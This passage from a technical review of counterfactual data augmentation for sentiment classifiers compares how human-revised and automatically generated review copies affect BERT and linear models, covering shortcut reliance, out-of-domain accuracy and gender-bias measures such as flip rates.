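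| 19,000 originals | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revisions | 93.2% | 93.9% |

Training on the even mixture gives accuracy 1.1 points higher on original reviews and 12.9 points higher on revised ones than training on the 1,707 originals alone. Compared with training on 3,400 originals, accuracy is 1.7 points lower on original reviews and 9.0 points higher on revised ones. So about 30% of the apparent gain on revised reviews comes from having more data.

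With 488 test reviews, the 1.7-point difference is about eight reviews and could easily be chance. The 9.0-point difference is about 44 reviews, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Even training on 19,000 original reviews doesn't make up that difference, since it gives 88.3% accuracy on revised reviews.

Adding the revisions helped the linear models more than it helped BERT. A support vector machine trained on 3,400 original reviews scored 85.1% on originals but only 54.3% on revised reviews, which is close to chance. When trained on the mixture, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revised reviews. Pretraining evidently prevents much of this drop in BERT, even when BERT is trained only on originals.

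The revised test probably overstates the benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote both the training and test revisions. Revised reviews also seem easier to classify. The support vector machine scored 91.2% on revised reviews after training on revisions, but only 80.0% on original reviews after training on the same number of originals. People asked to reverse a label may use blunter words than ordinary reviewers, and a classifier can learn their habits.

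The result with 19,000 originals is surprisingly good. The revisions cover only about 9% of those reviews, so by the earlier formula, 84% of a shortcut's imbalance should remain. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, roughly fits the formula. Its accuracy on revised reviews rose only from 42.8% to 48.4%, compared with 91.2% when it was trained on the even mixture.

BERT's accuracy rose by 5.6 points. BERT may be able to learn from relatively few pairs which kinds of words matter, or it may have picked up the workers' writing habits. Testing on text from other sources would help distinguish these explanations, but Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton ran that test only with the smaller datasets.

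Someone with many originals and few copies can give the pairs more weight. With 19,000 originals and 1,707 copies, counting every text in a pair five times would halve the imbalance, but the classifier may then start to memorize those reviews.

### Copies made by replacing words

The programs that replace sentiment-carrying words give a worse trade-off. Wang and Culotta trained logistic regression on the same IMDb reviews and on sentences from Kindle reviews. They edited 500 Kindle test sentences themselves.

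| Copies added to the originals | IMDb, original | IMDb, revised | Kindle, original | Kindle, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Automatic, words found by the program | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Automatic, short hand-marked list | 76.0% | 81.8% | 88.2% | 66.2% |
| Automatic, full hand-marked list | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Crowd workers' revisions | 81.8% | 86.9% | – | – |

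(The short lists have 65 words for IMDb and 76 for Kindle. The full lists have 282 and 264.)

With the fully automatic method, accuracy on IMDb rose by 12.9 points on revised reviews and fell by 7.4 on original ones. Wang and Culotta say it fell because the new classifier relies less on shortcuts that still work in the original test. That can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd workers' revisions also weakened the shortcuts but left accuracy on original reviews at 81.8%.

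A more likely cause is myopia, since the program leaves many opinions in a copy unchanged. This would explain why longer word lists recover part of the loss on IMDb. Kindle doesn't fit this pattern. Moving from the short list to the full one raised accuracy by 5.8 points on revised sentences but lowered it by 13.0 on original ones, so the short list is the better choice there.

Wang and Culotta also tried an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in order, and the trade-off was worse. With the fully automatic copies, its accuracy on original IMDb reviews fell from 81.1% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on revised ones rose only from 70.0% to 73.7%. The amount of data doesn't explain much of this pattern. When they cut the logistic regression mixture down to the size of the original dataset, accuracies changed by less than four points and the trends stayed the same.

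Yang and colleagues, whose program uses an opinion lexicon and a masked language model, report a gain on both tests. BERT's accuracy on original reviews rose from 87.4% to 90.6%. But the higher figure comes from training on 3,400 texts instead of 1,700, and Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had already reached 90.2% with 3,400 unedited reviews. The remaining difference of 0.4 points is equivalent to two reviews out of 488.

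Yang and colleagues have a better argument on the revised reviews, where training on their mixture gave 92.2% accuracy, 6.1 points above the 86.1% from training on 3,400 originals. Crowd workers' revisions gave 95.1%, but Yang and colleagues point out that the same group wrote the test. A program made Yang and colleagues' copies, so the workers' habits can't explain the 6.1 points, and in that respect the result is cleaner than the larger gain from human revisions.

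### Reviews from other sources

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton also tested their classifiers on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data, comparing training on the mixture with training on 3,400 original examples. The mixture raised BERT's accuracy by 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp. Across five kinds of model, it improved accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was a network using ELMo word representations, whose accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Amazon.

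In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with ten training runs per method and equal amounts of data. The table shows their BERT results beside the earlier ones.

| Study | Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton | Originals | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton | Originals and human revisions | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |
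| Yang and colleagues | Originals | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Originals and automatic copies | 84.7% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Originals | 86.4% | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Originals and human revisions | 86.4% | 83.3% | 89.9% |

Models trained on the three mixtures score within about two points of each other on every source, while the baselines differ by six to nine points. The reported gains therefore depend mostly on how well each team's baseline did, and the strongest baseline leaves little room for improvement. The test samples probably differ somewhat between the studies, but that should have changed the mixtures' scores as well.

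In Qiu and colleagues' runs, the revisions raised accuracy by about three points on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and by 1.6 points on Twitter. They made no difference on Amazon and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on Yelp. Average accuracy over the four tests rose from 85.4% to 86.3%. On original IMDb reviews, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.2%, close to what Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had found.

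Qiu and colleagues suggest that Yelp resembles the training data, which would explain the loss there. Yelp and IMDb reviews are both fairly long, while tweets and SST-2 sentences are short. A classifier that relies on background words has fewer of them in a short text, so it makes sense that the revisions help more on short texts.

Accuracy on IMDb also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points for classifiers trained on the mixture and 1.7 for those trained only on originals. A study that trains each classifier once could therefore find a two-point difference in either direction by chance.

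Yang and colleagues' gains average 6.5 points, but more than half of the total comes from Twitter, where their baseline is unusually low. Their two tables also give different training sizes for that baseline, 3,400 originals in one and 1,700 in the other. If it was 1,700, some of the gain comes from doubling the data, which alone added 2.8 points on original IMDb reviews.

The size-matched results support a gain of about one point for BERT on text from other sources, with larger gains on short texts. The first study measured gains of 3.6 to 5.1 points, but a better-trained baseline would probably have removed most of them.

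### Larger models gain less

Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with three models, each with about three times as many parameters as the smaller BERT. The arrows show accuracy without and with the automatic copies.

| Model | Parameters | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 87.4% → 90.6% | 82.2% → 92.2% |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 91.2% → 91.8% | 93.0% → 94.1% |
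| XLNet-large | 340 million | 95.3% → 94.9% | 93.9% → 95.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 93.4% → 94.1% | 93.0% → 94.3% |

On revised reviews, the gain is 10.0 points for the smaller BERT and 1.1 to 1.6 points for the larger models. The larger models' smaller room for improvement explains only part of this difference, because the copies removed 56% of the smaller BERT's errors on these reviews and 16% to 26% of the larger models' errors.

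Before they were trained on any copies, the larger models did almost as well on revised reviews as on original ones, and BERT-large did better on the revised ones. This suggests that shortcuts learned from 1,700 reviews had little influence on these models, at least on this test. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that larger pretrained models may be less sensitive to such patterns.

The evidence for a trend with model size is limited, because the three larger models are all about the same size and their pretraining differs from BERT-base's. The augmented training set also has twice as many texts as the original, so some of these small gains may come from the extra data.

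Qiu and colleagues' size-matched results show the same pattern, though weakly. Human revisions added an average of 1.1 points across the four outside tests for a small sentence encoder derived from BERT, 0.9 for BERT-base and 0.5 for RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa-base is no deeper than BERT-base but had much more pretraining, so pretraining may matter as much as size.

For language models with billions of parameters, the more recent evidence is indirect. *Inoculation Prompting* showed that Llama 3 8B can learn a planted link between ambiance and sentiment, so size alone doesn't prevent a model from learning shortcuts. In *MACRO*, from 2026, even the best counterfactuals raised Gemma3-12B's average topic accuracy by less than a point. That small gain would fit the trend, but classifying sentences by topic is a different task. A size-matched test on reviews, with a deliberately strong shortcut, would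 be more informative.

### CoBA on the full IMDb dataset

Jin and colleagues used the full IMDb and SST-2 datasets instead of a sample of 1,700 reviews. Their program, CoBA, breaks a review into short statements and has a language model rewrite some of them to fit the opposite label. The table gives accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews.

| Texts added to the originals | BERT | DeBERTaV3 | T5 | ModernBERT |
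| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.5% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 94.1% |
| Paraphrases with the same label (AugGPT) | 92.2% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| New reviews from a language model (GPT3Mix) | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| AutoCAD copies | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Crowd workers' revisions | 93.2% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| CoBA copies | 95.4% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

CoBA raised BERT's accuracy by 3.9 points and ModernBERT's by 2.8. It removed almost half of each model's errors, so ModernBERT's better pretraining did not reduce the relative gain. This goes against the trend in Yang and colleagues' results, though testing on ordinary reviews is different from testing on revised ones.

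The experiment already uses the full training set, so no labeled reviews are left for a size-matched baseline. The closest substitutes are the second and third rows, which add text from a language model without reversing any reviews. CoBA beats the better of the two by 1.5 points for BERT, 1.1 for T5 and 0.6 for ModernBERT, and ties with it for DeBERTaV3. Most of the gain over the unaugmented models therefore seems to come from extra text written by a capable language model.

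The training set contains only 1,707 of the crowd workers' revisions, enough for 7% of the training reviews, yet they gave ModernBERT its best score in this comparison. The result for BERT is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues found a gain of 1.7 points from these revisions, while Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found none when they added them to 19,000 originals. BERT without augmentation also scored higher in the second study, at 93.2%, although that study's test contained only shorter reviews.

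Jin and colleagues then turned off parts of CoBA and trained BERT on IMDb again:

| Changes to the statements | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Neither change | 94.9% |
| Shuffling only | 95.7% |
| Gender swaps only | 92.9% |
| Both | 95.4% |

The first row is 3.4 points above BERT without copies, so splitting and rebuilding the reviews accounts for most of CoBA's gain. It is unclear whether those copies had reversed labels. Jin and colleagues describe them as rebuilt "without any modifications", which would make them paraphrases. But direct paraphrases from the same language model gave only 92.2%, and it would be odd if paraphrasing through short statements worked so much better. They may have meant that they reversed the sentiment but left out shuffling and gender swaps.

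Shuffling the neutral statements raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Gender swaps lowered it by 2.0 points without shuffling and 0.3 with it. There is no obvious reason why the order of neutral statements should change the effect of a gender swap. Jin and colleagues recommend leaving out the swaps if the training data have no significant bias. That is reasonable if accuracy is the only goal, but the swaps are meant to reduce bias, which accuracy doesn't measure.

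Other settings made a larger difference. CoBA normally takes the five most important words from each of its classifiers. With three words, BERT's accuracy was 91.7%, almost the same as with no copies. It was 94.9% with ten words and 92.8% with 20. The reported 95.4% uses the best number of words and of classifiers. If Jin and colleagues chose these settings by their accuracy on the test reviews, the result is somewhat too optimistic, and a new dataset would need its own search on validation data.

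### A baseline of 52.3% on revised reviews

To check whether CoBA reduces the use of shortcuts, Jin and colleagues tested BERT on the crowd workers' revised reviews. Its accuracy was 52.3% when trained without copies, 86.1% with AutoCAD's copies and 87.2% with CoBA's. They conclude that ordinary BERT is vulnerable to shortcuts and that both programs largely fix this.

The first figure is hard to believe. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton measured 82.2% with 1,707 originals and 88.3% with 19,000. In *C2L*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured an average of 89.3% over three runs with 1,707 originals. Jin and colleagues' BERT also scored 91.5% on ordinary IMDb reviews. If it did equally well on the original versions of the revised reviews, it must have given both reviews the same label in at least 39% of the pairs. The same calculation for Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's experiment with 19,000 originals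 gives a minimum of 5%.

Several mistakes could produce a number like this:

- **A failed training run.** BERT sometimes ends up giving nearly every text the same label, which would score about 50% on a balanced test. The baseline would then have to come from a different run than the one that scored 91.5%.
- **A weaker model.** Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's support vector machine scored 51.0% on revised reviews and their LSTM 55.7%, so 52.3% would be normal for a model without pretraining.
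- **Wrong labels in the test.** Suppose the test contained originals and revisions, all with the original labels. A BERT model that is right on 93.2% of the originals and 88.3% of the revisions would then score (93.2 + 11.7)/2, or about 52%. The match is striking, but the same mistake should have lowered the scores with copies too, unless Jin and colleagues ran those tests separately.

(The iFlip study had a similarly low baseline, but its classifier was also poor on ordinary reviews.)

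The 35-point improvement isn't good evidence for CoBA, because BERT trained with CoBA's copies scored 87.2%, slightly below what other teams got from BERT without any copies. This doesn't show that CoBA fails to reduce shortcuts, since those teams may have used different settings. To measure CoBA's effect, Jin and colleagues would need to retrain BERT several times with the copies and several times without them, then test all the models on the same revised reviews.

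Jin and colleagues' test on other sources has a different problem. They report that, for models trained on IMDb, CoBA raised the score from 63.2% to 83.2% on SST-2 and from 61.2% to 74.0% on Yelp. The score is the area under a curve, and guessing would give 50%. One rival method in the table, ReAct, was designed to detect inputs unlike the training data, and they took its score from a benchmark for that task.

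If the other rows measure the same thing, they show how well a model can tell SST-2 or Yelp texts from IMDb reviews, not positive texts from negative ones. The low baseline supports this reading, since Choi and colleagues' BERT, also trained on IMDb without copies, labeled 86.9% of SST-2 sentences correctly. So these scores shouldn't go in the same column as the Amazon, Twitter and Yelp accuracies above.

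### Training that uses the pairs

Shuffling originals and copies together discards the information about which copy belongs to which review. Qiu and colleagues keep each pair in the same batch and add a contrastive loss, which compares the classifier's representations of different texts. They aim to reduce the myopia caused by incomplete edits.

For each text, the contrastive loss rewards similarity to texts with the same label and penalizes similarity to texts with the opposite label, including the text's own edited copy. If $s_p$ is the similarity to a text with the same label and $s_n$ the similarity to each text with the opposite label, the loss is

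$$-\log\frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{e^{s_p/\tau}+\sum_n e^{s_n/\tau}},$$

averaged over the texts with the same label. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the loss concentrates on the most similar texts. The full training loss is a weighted average of this and the usual loss.

Suppose a positive review has a similarity of 0.8 to another positive review, 0.9 to its negative copy and 0.1 to an unrelated negative review. With a temperature of $\tau=0.5$, the contrastive loss is 0.90. If training lowers the similarity to the negative copy to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.40.

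To separate a positive review from its edited copy, the classifier has to use the words that the editor changed. But an unrelated negative review differs in all its opinions, including the kinds that editors tend to miss, so separating it from the positive review encourages the classifier to keep using those opinions. Qiu and colleagues argue that this second comparison is what counteracts myopia.

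The balance depends on the batch size. In the example, the copy accounts for about half of the terms in the denominator, so it strongly influences training. With 50 unrelated negative reviews instead of one, its share would drop to 8%. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that accuracy first improved with larger batches, then leveled off or fell slightly.

They tested each part separately, with the same number of training texts in every row. "Other sources" is the average of Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and SST-2.

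| Training | BERT, IMDb | BERT, other sources | RoBERTa, IMDb | RoBERTa, other sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals, usual loss | 90.2% | 85.4% | 92.7% | 87.1% |
| Originals, contrastive loss (CouCL) | 85.7% | 86.4% | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| Mixture, usual loss | 88.2% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| Mixture, pairs kept together | 88.2% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| Mixture, contrastive loss | 89.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 89.1% |
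| Mixture, both (PairCFR) | 89.6% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 89.9% |

PairCFR recovers most of the accuracy that training on the mixture loses on IMDb, and it more than doubles BERT's accuracy gain on data from other sources. Most of the improvement comes from the contrastive loss, and a smaller part comes from keeping the pairs together.

The second row is CouCL, an earlier method that uses no edited copies. It picks original reviews that the classifier is unsure about and contrasts them. With RoBERTa, it scored 89.5% on other sources, well above the plain mixture and only 0.4 points below PairCFR. With BERT, PairCFR's lead is larger, and CouCL also loses 4.5 points on IMDb. So for a well-pretrained model, the choice of loss may matter more than the edited copies, and a team with a limited budget could try changing the loss first.

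Fan and colleagues, who described the myopia problem, propose two other additions to the loss. One favors features that predict the label equally well in the original and augmented datasets. The other limits how much the representation of the unchanged features can differ between an original and its counterfactual. They report gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on unfamiliar data across sentiment and inference tasks. When Qiu and colleagues tested the method on reviews, it scored 86.3% on other sources with BERT, the same as the plain mixture, and 89.0% with RoBERTa, 1.4 points higher than the plain mixture.

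### Contrasting masked words instead of written copies

C2L, the method of Choi and colleagues, doesn't need a rewritten review at all:

1. The program ranks words by how strongly small changes to their representations affect the classifier's loss.
2. It takes the highest-ranked word in a text, and a masked language model proposes four replacements. If the classifier labels two of the resulting texts positive and two negative, the word counts as sentiment-carrying. Otherwise the program tries the next word.
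3. It makes one version of the text with this word hidden, and another with a different word hidden.
4. Training moves the original closer to the second version than to the first.

For "the movie was boring", the first version hides "boring", so its sentiment is unknown. The second might hide "movie". The loss is $\max(0,\,1+d_2-d_1)$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the original's distances to the first and second versions. The loss is zero when the first version is at least one unit farther from the original than the second.

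With this method, nobody has to find an antonym or assign a new label, so a copy can't get the wrong label. But the word test depends on the classifier. If the classifier has learned to associate horror with bad reviews, replacing "horror" with other genres could split the four predictions evenly, and "horror" would count as a sentiment-carrying word.

With 1,707 original IMDb reviews for training, C2L raised BERT's accuracy from 90.6% to 91.3% on original reviews and from 89.3% to 92.6% on revised ones. Hiding the highest-ranked word without testing replacements gave 91.9% on revised reviews, so the testing added only 0.7 points. Across six combinations of training and test data from IMDb, SST-2 and food reviews, C2L raised accuracy on unfamiliar sources by an average of 1.9 points. The extra predictions added about five hours to training on SST-2.

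Cheng and colleagues use a similar contrast but choose the words by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. (The formula they print rewards similarity to the version without the sentiment-carrying words, which is the reverse of their aim and presumably a sign error.)

On the same three kinds of data, their method raised BERT's average accuracy on unfamiliar sources by 2.4 points. When they chose the words by matching similar sentences instead, the gain was 1.3 points, so a better word list accounts for nearly half of the improvement. Unlike the plain mixture, the method also helped on familiar data, raising BERT's accuracy from 90.6% to 93.7% on SST-2 and from 89.3% to 89.6% on IMDb.

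The results on food reviews are hard to interpret because 79% of the reviews in Cheng and colleagues' dataset are positive. If the test reviews have the same mix, a classifier that always answers "positive" would score 79%. BERT trained on SST-2 scored 81.3% on food reviews before the contrastive training and 84.4% after it. Accuracy on equal numbers of positive and negative food reviews would be a much better measure of the improvement.

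## Measuring reliance on shortcuts and group words

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but rely on different words. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 book reviews with "free" are negative. A classifier that labels all 100 negative is 80% accurate on them, and one that ignores "free" and relies on the words that express opinions could also be 80% accurate. Testing on revised reviews helps to tell the two apart, but a classifier can also score better on them by learning the editors' habits.

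Accuracy is even less informative about group words. A classifier could score every review of an actress slightly lower than the same review of an actor, and its accuracy would barely change if few of those scores crossed the line between positive and negative. Jin and colleagues' copies raised BERT's accuracy on IMDb, but the gain doesn't show whether the classifier became less sensitive to gender.

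Researchers can measure a classifier's reliance on a single word more directly by reading the word's weight, estimating how much it contributed to one prediction, or replacing it and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Flip rates and score gaps

Suppose a classifier gives the following probabilities of a positive label to four invented pairs of sentences. Anything above 0.5 counts as positive.

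| Sentence | With "actor" | With "actress" | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The … is superb." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "The … is decent." | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| "The … is dull." | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "The … is terrible." | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when only a group word is swapped. Only the second pair has scores on opposite sides of 0.5, so the flip rate is 25%. This classifier would have 100% accuracy on a test set containing only the "actor" versions.

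The score gap is calculated from the probabilities themselves. The average gap is 0.05 in favor of actors, which shows which group does better, but gaps in opposite directions cancel in this average. Averaging the sizes of the gaps without their direction avoids the cancellation and gives 0.075, but it doesn't show which group is favored. A flip rate misses the "dull" pair, although its gap is as large as the one that changed a label, so it makes sense to report a flip rate and a score gap together.

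Qian and colleagues, who built the PANDA dataset of rewritten texts, call their version of the flip rate the "fairscore". Their trained rewriter changes the gender, race or age of a person mentioned in each test text. The fairscore is the percentage of predictions that change as a result, so a lower score is better.

A low flip rate is informative only if the classifier is also accurate, because a classifier that labels everything positive has a flip rate of zero. Flip rates also need a baseline, since almost any change of wording will alter a few predictions. If replacing "actor" with "performer" flips 2% of the labels and replacing it with "actress" also flips 2%, gender probably isn't the reason.

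The same test works for shortcuts. Replacing "free" with "long" in a few hundred reviews and counting how many of the classifier's labels change would directly measure how much it depends on "free". Most studies of edited copies report word weights instead.

### The weights of "free" and "awesome"

In logistic regression, a word with weight $w$ multiplies the odds of a positive label by $e^w$. Wang and Culotta list the weights of several words before and after adding copies of the training texts with the sentiment words reversed. The last two columns below convert each weight into the probability of a positive label for a text that would otherwise be at 50%.

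| Word | Weight before | Weight after | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "free" | −1.41 | −0.92 | 20% | 29% |
| "movie" | −0.24 | 0.03 | 44% | 51% |
| "terrible" | −1.28 | −2.34 | 22% | 9% |
| "awesome" | 0.58 | 1.84 | 64% | 86% |

All four changes are in the right direction, but "free" is still a fairly strong negative signal. If it were the only word in the model, its two weights would mean that 80% and 71% of the reviews containing it were negative. Flipping about a sixth of those reviews would produce that change. This estimate is rough because other words also affect the weight, but it is consistent with a program that can't copy a review unless it contains a listed sentiment word.

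Training with counterfactual copies can reverse a single prediction. The original classifier labeled "Really good movie" as negative because "good" had a weight of 0.231 and "movie" had a weight of −0.236. In these data, "movie" is associated with low ratings and "film" with high ones. After training with the copies, the weights were 0.714 for "good" and 0.028 for "movie", and the classifier correctly labeled the phrase as positive.

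Comparing two words' weights within one classifier is safer than comparing one word's weight before and after augmentation. Logistic regression normally includes a penalty on large weights, and in the software Wang and Culotta used, the penalty matters less as the dataset grows. Adding thousands of copies can therefore make weights larger in general. This may explain part of the increase for "awesome" and "terrible", but it can't explain why the weight for "movie" shrank.

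### How little a few chosen words prove

A paper's authors naturally pick examples that illustrate their point, and these are much more dramatic than the average. Wang and Culotta also calculated how the size of the weights changed for all words in the texts that the new classifier corrected:

| Data | Sentiment-carrying words, average change | Other words, average change | Sentiment-carrying words, total per text | Other words, total per text |
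| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb, whole reviews | +0.33 | −0.01 | +1.89 | −0.73 |
| IMDb, single sentences | +0.30 | −0.04 | +0.44 | −0.63 |
| Kindle sentences | +0.32 | −0.11 | +0.29 | −0.77 |

In the Kindle data, the weight of "free" shrank by 0.49, more than four times the average for other words. The weight of "awesome" grew by about four times the average for sentiment words. In whole IMDb reviews, the weight of the typical word that carries no sentiment hardly changed.

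Small changes can still add up, because a text contains many more of these other words. In the single sentences, their combined change was larger than that of the sentiment-carrying words. In whole reviews it was smaller, so the classifier improved there mainly by relying more on words like "awesome" and only partly by relying less on shortcuts.

Even these averages are too favorable, because they include only texts that the original classifier got wrong and the new one got right. The new classifier also made mistakes that the original didn't, and its accuracy fell on original IMDb reviews. A fairer summary would cover every test text, or a list of words chosen before training.

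### Attributions in BERT

BERT-style models have no single weight for each word, so researchers use attributions, which estimate how much a word contributed to one prediction. Yang and colleagues report attributions for two sentences, before and after training BERT on their automatically generated copies. A positive attribution means the word pushed the prediction toward a positive label.

| Sentence | Word | Before | After |
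| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive, praising a film by Nolan | "superb" | 0.213 | 0.627 |
| | "film" | 0.446 | 0.019 |
| | "Nolan" | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Negative, but with praise for the lead actress | "poor" | −0.551 | −0.999 |
| | "film" | −0.257 | −0.0000007 |
| | "actress" | −0.020 | −0.000001 |

Before training on the copies, "film" contributed twice as much as "superb" to the positive prediction, but afterwards it contributed almost nothing. The word also shifted the predictions for the two sentences in opposite directions, so BERT had probably learned to treat it as further support for whatever the rest of the sentence expressed. If BERT had simply learned that "film" is positive, the word would have shifted both predictions towards positive.

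The table gives very little evidence about group words or names. "Actress" had a small effect to begin with, and the attribution for "Nolan" didn't fall. Two sentences are far too few to establish how BERT treats "film" in general.

The tiny numbers in the second sentence may partly result from how Yang and colleagues measure importance. If they used the same score as for choosing which words to edit, it is the proportional drop in the classifier's output probability when a word is masked, which depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose masking "film" always lowers the log-odds (the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability) by 1. If the log-odds start at 2, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, a drop of 17%. If they start at 10, it falls by less than 0.01%. The word has the same influence in both cases but looks irrelevant when the classifier is more confident.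 Comparing log-odds instead of probabilities avoids this problem.

The attribution method also affects the results. On SST-2, Jin and colleagues' four models agreed on the top words almost twice as often with LIME as with Shapley values. Attributions are useful for finding words to investigate, but replacing those words in many texts is a better way to measure how much the classifier depends on them.

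### Paired sentences and the Equity Evaluation Corpus

The best-known test for group words is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad published in 2018. It contains pairs like "Monica feels angry" and "Albert feels angry". Da, Bossa and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reducing Bias in Sentiment Analysis Models Through Causal Mediation Analysis* that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 sentiment systems and found that most tended to give higher scores to sentences about one gender or race.

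Da and colleagues used seven of the corpus's templates. They filled each one with 60 names or phrases, such as "my mother" and "my father", and 20 words for anger, fear, sadness or joy, which makes 8,400 sentences in total. The sentences are easy to control because only the person differs within a pair, but they are much shorter and simpler than real reviews.

### Training BERT to give both versions the same score

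Adding swapped copies encourages a classifier to treat both versions of a text alike, but doesn't require it to. As Wang and Culotta describe, Garg and colleagues (2019) used copies in this way for a classifier of toxic comments, with a fixed list of 50 words whose replacement shouldn't change the label. Da and colleagues went further and added a penalty for any difference between the two versions. Their procedure has four steps:

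1. Fine-tune BERT on SST-2 (6,920 training sentences in their version) or on 51,000 Amazon reviews.
2. Swap the gendered words to make pairs of sentences, 493 from SST-2 and 8,000 from the Amazon data.
3. Find the layers of BERT through which gender has the most effect on the prediction.
4. Train those layers and the output layer further on the pairs, and leave the rest of BERT unchanged.

Step 3 uses causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one part of a system. Suppose BERT gives "The situation makes the boy feel sad" a score of 0.20 and the version with "girl" a score of 0.14. The total effect of the swap is 0.06. The program then runs the "boy" sentence again, but sets one neuron to the value it had for the "girl" sentence. If the score changes to 0.19, the effect through that neuron is 0.01. (The scores are invented.)

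Da and colleagues did this for 9,216 neurons, 768 in each of BERT's 12 layers, and added up the effects in each layer. The effects were concentrated in the last four layers for SST-2 and the last three for Amazon. The early layers may still contain information about gender in the neurons for the word "boy" or "girl" itself. The analysis covers only the neurons for the marker at the start of the text, which represents the whole text in the last layer.

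In step 4, the loss for a sentence $z$ and its swapped version $\tilde z$ is

$$L_{\text{label}}(z)+\lambda\,\bigl(1-\cos(g(z),g(\tilde z))\bigr),$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual classification loss and $g$ is the representation from the sentiment classifier. The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction. Da and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10,000 for SST-2 and 1,000 for Amazon. With the higher value, even a cosine of 0.9999 adds 1 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct label a probability of only 37%.

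The training reduced the difference between male and female sentences and slightly raised accuracy on the corpus. Training all 12 layers with the same kind of penalty also reduced the difference, but accuracy fell as the penalty grew. Leaving most of BERT unchanged therefore seems to preserve what it has learned about sentiment.

Da and colleagues mainly measure bias with the Wasserstein distance, which compares the overall distribution of scores for male sentences with the distribution for female ones. Differences within pairs can therefore cancel out. If two female sentences score 0.6 and 0.8 and their male versions score 0.8 and 0.6, the distance is zero, although the scores in each pair differ by 0.2. They also plotted the gaps within pairs, and these shrank too, so such canceling can't explain the whole improvement.

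The accuracy result is harder to apply to reviews. Three of the four emotions in the corpus are negative, so a classifier that always answers "negative" would be right 75% of the time. The extra training may have improved accuracy on these short templates without helping on real text. Da and colleagues recommend measuring the balance between accuracy and fairness on real-world data.

### PANDA's results on film reviews

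Qian and colleagues tested swaps on real sentences, including SST-2. They fine-tuned five models on either the original training texts or rewritten versions, which replaced the originals rather than being added to them. Two of the models, called FairBERTa, have the same design as RoBERTa, but their pretraining data included rewritten text. The sizes below are amounts of pretraining text, and the arrows go from original to rewritten fine-tuning data.

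| Model | Accuracy on SST-2 | Flip rate on SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, 3 GB | 88.5% → 89.0% | 2.55% → 1.53% |
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 93.7% → 93.6% | 4.08% → 2.55% |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 93.5% → 94.5% | 2.55% → 0.41% |
| FairBERTa, 3 GB | 91.4% → 90.3% | 2.55% → 2.05% |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 92.4% → 93.2% | 2.55% → 4.08% |

On average, the flip rate fell from 2.9% to 2.1%, and accuracy stayed at about 92%. Four models improved and one got worse.

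These differences come from very few sentences. The values 1.53%, 2.55% and 4.08% are what you'd get if 3, 5 or 8 predictions changed out of 196. If so, the increase for the last model and the decrease for the 16 GB version of RoBERTa are three sentences each, and either could easily be due to chance.

The results across five tasks are more convincing. Besides SST-2, these are judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a passage answers a question. The simple average of the five flip rates fell for all five models, from 4.8% to 3.5% overall. (Qian and colleagues print different averages for most of the models, with a larger improvement.)

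The same rewriter made the swaps for training and testing, which probably helps the models trained on its output, since they may have adapted to its choice of names and phrases. A test with swaps from another program, or with pairs written by people, would show whether the improvement extends to other wording.

The improvement for sentiment was small partly because about 97% of the labels on SST-2 already stayed the same after a swap. This fits the earlier observation that a strong opinion word often determines the prediction by itself. Flips should be more common in mildly worded or mixed reviews, so a test set with many such reviews would be more sensitive.

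### Tests written by language models

Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, use language models to write more varied test sentences than templates allow. The user names an attribute and the groups to compare, such as "religion" and four religions. The language model then does the rest:

1. It lists ideas that stereotypes link to each group.
2. It writes sentences that combine a group with one of these ideas.
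3. It rewrites each sentence for the other groups.
4. It produces further versions with different words, a different structure or a new topic.

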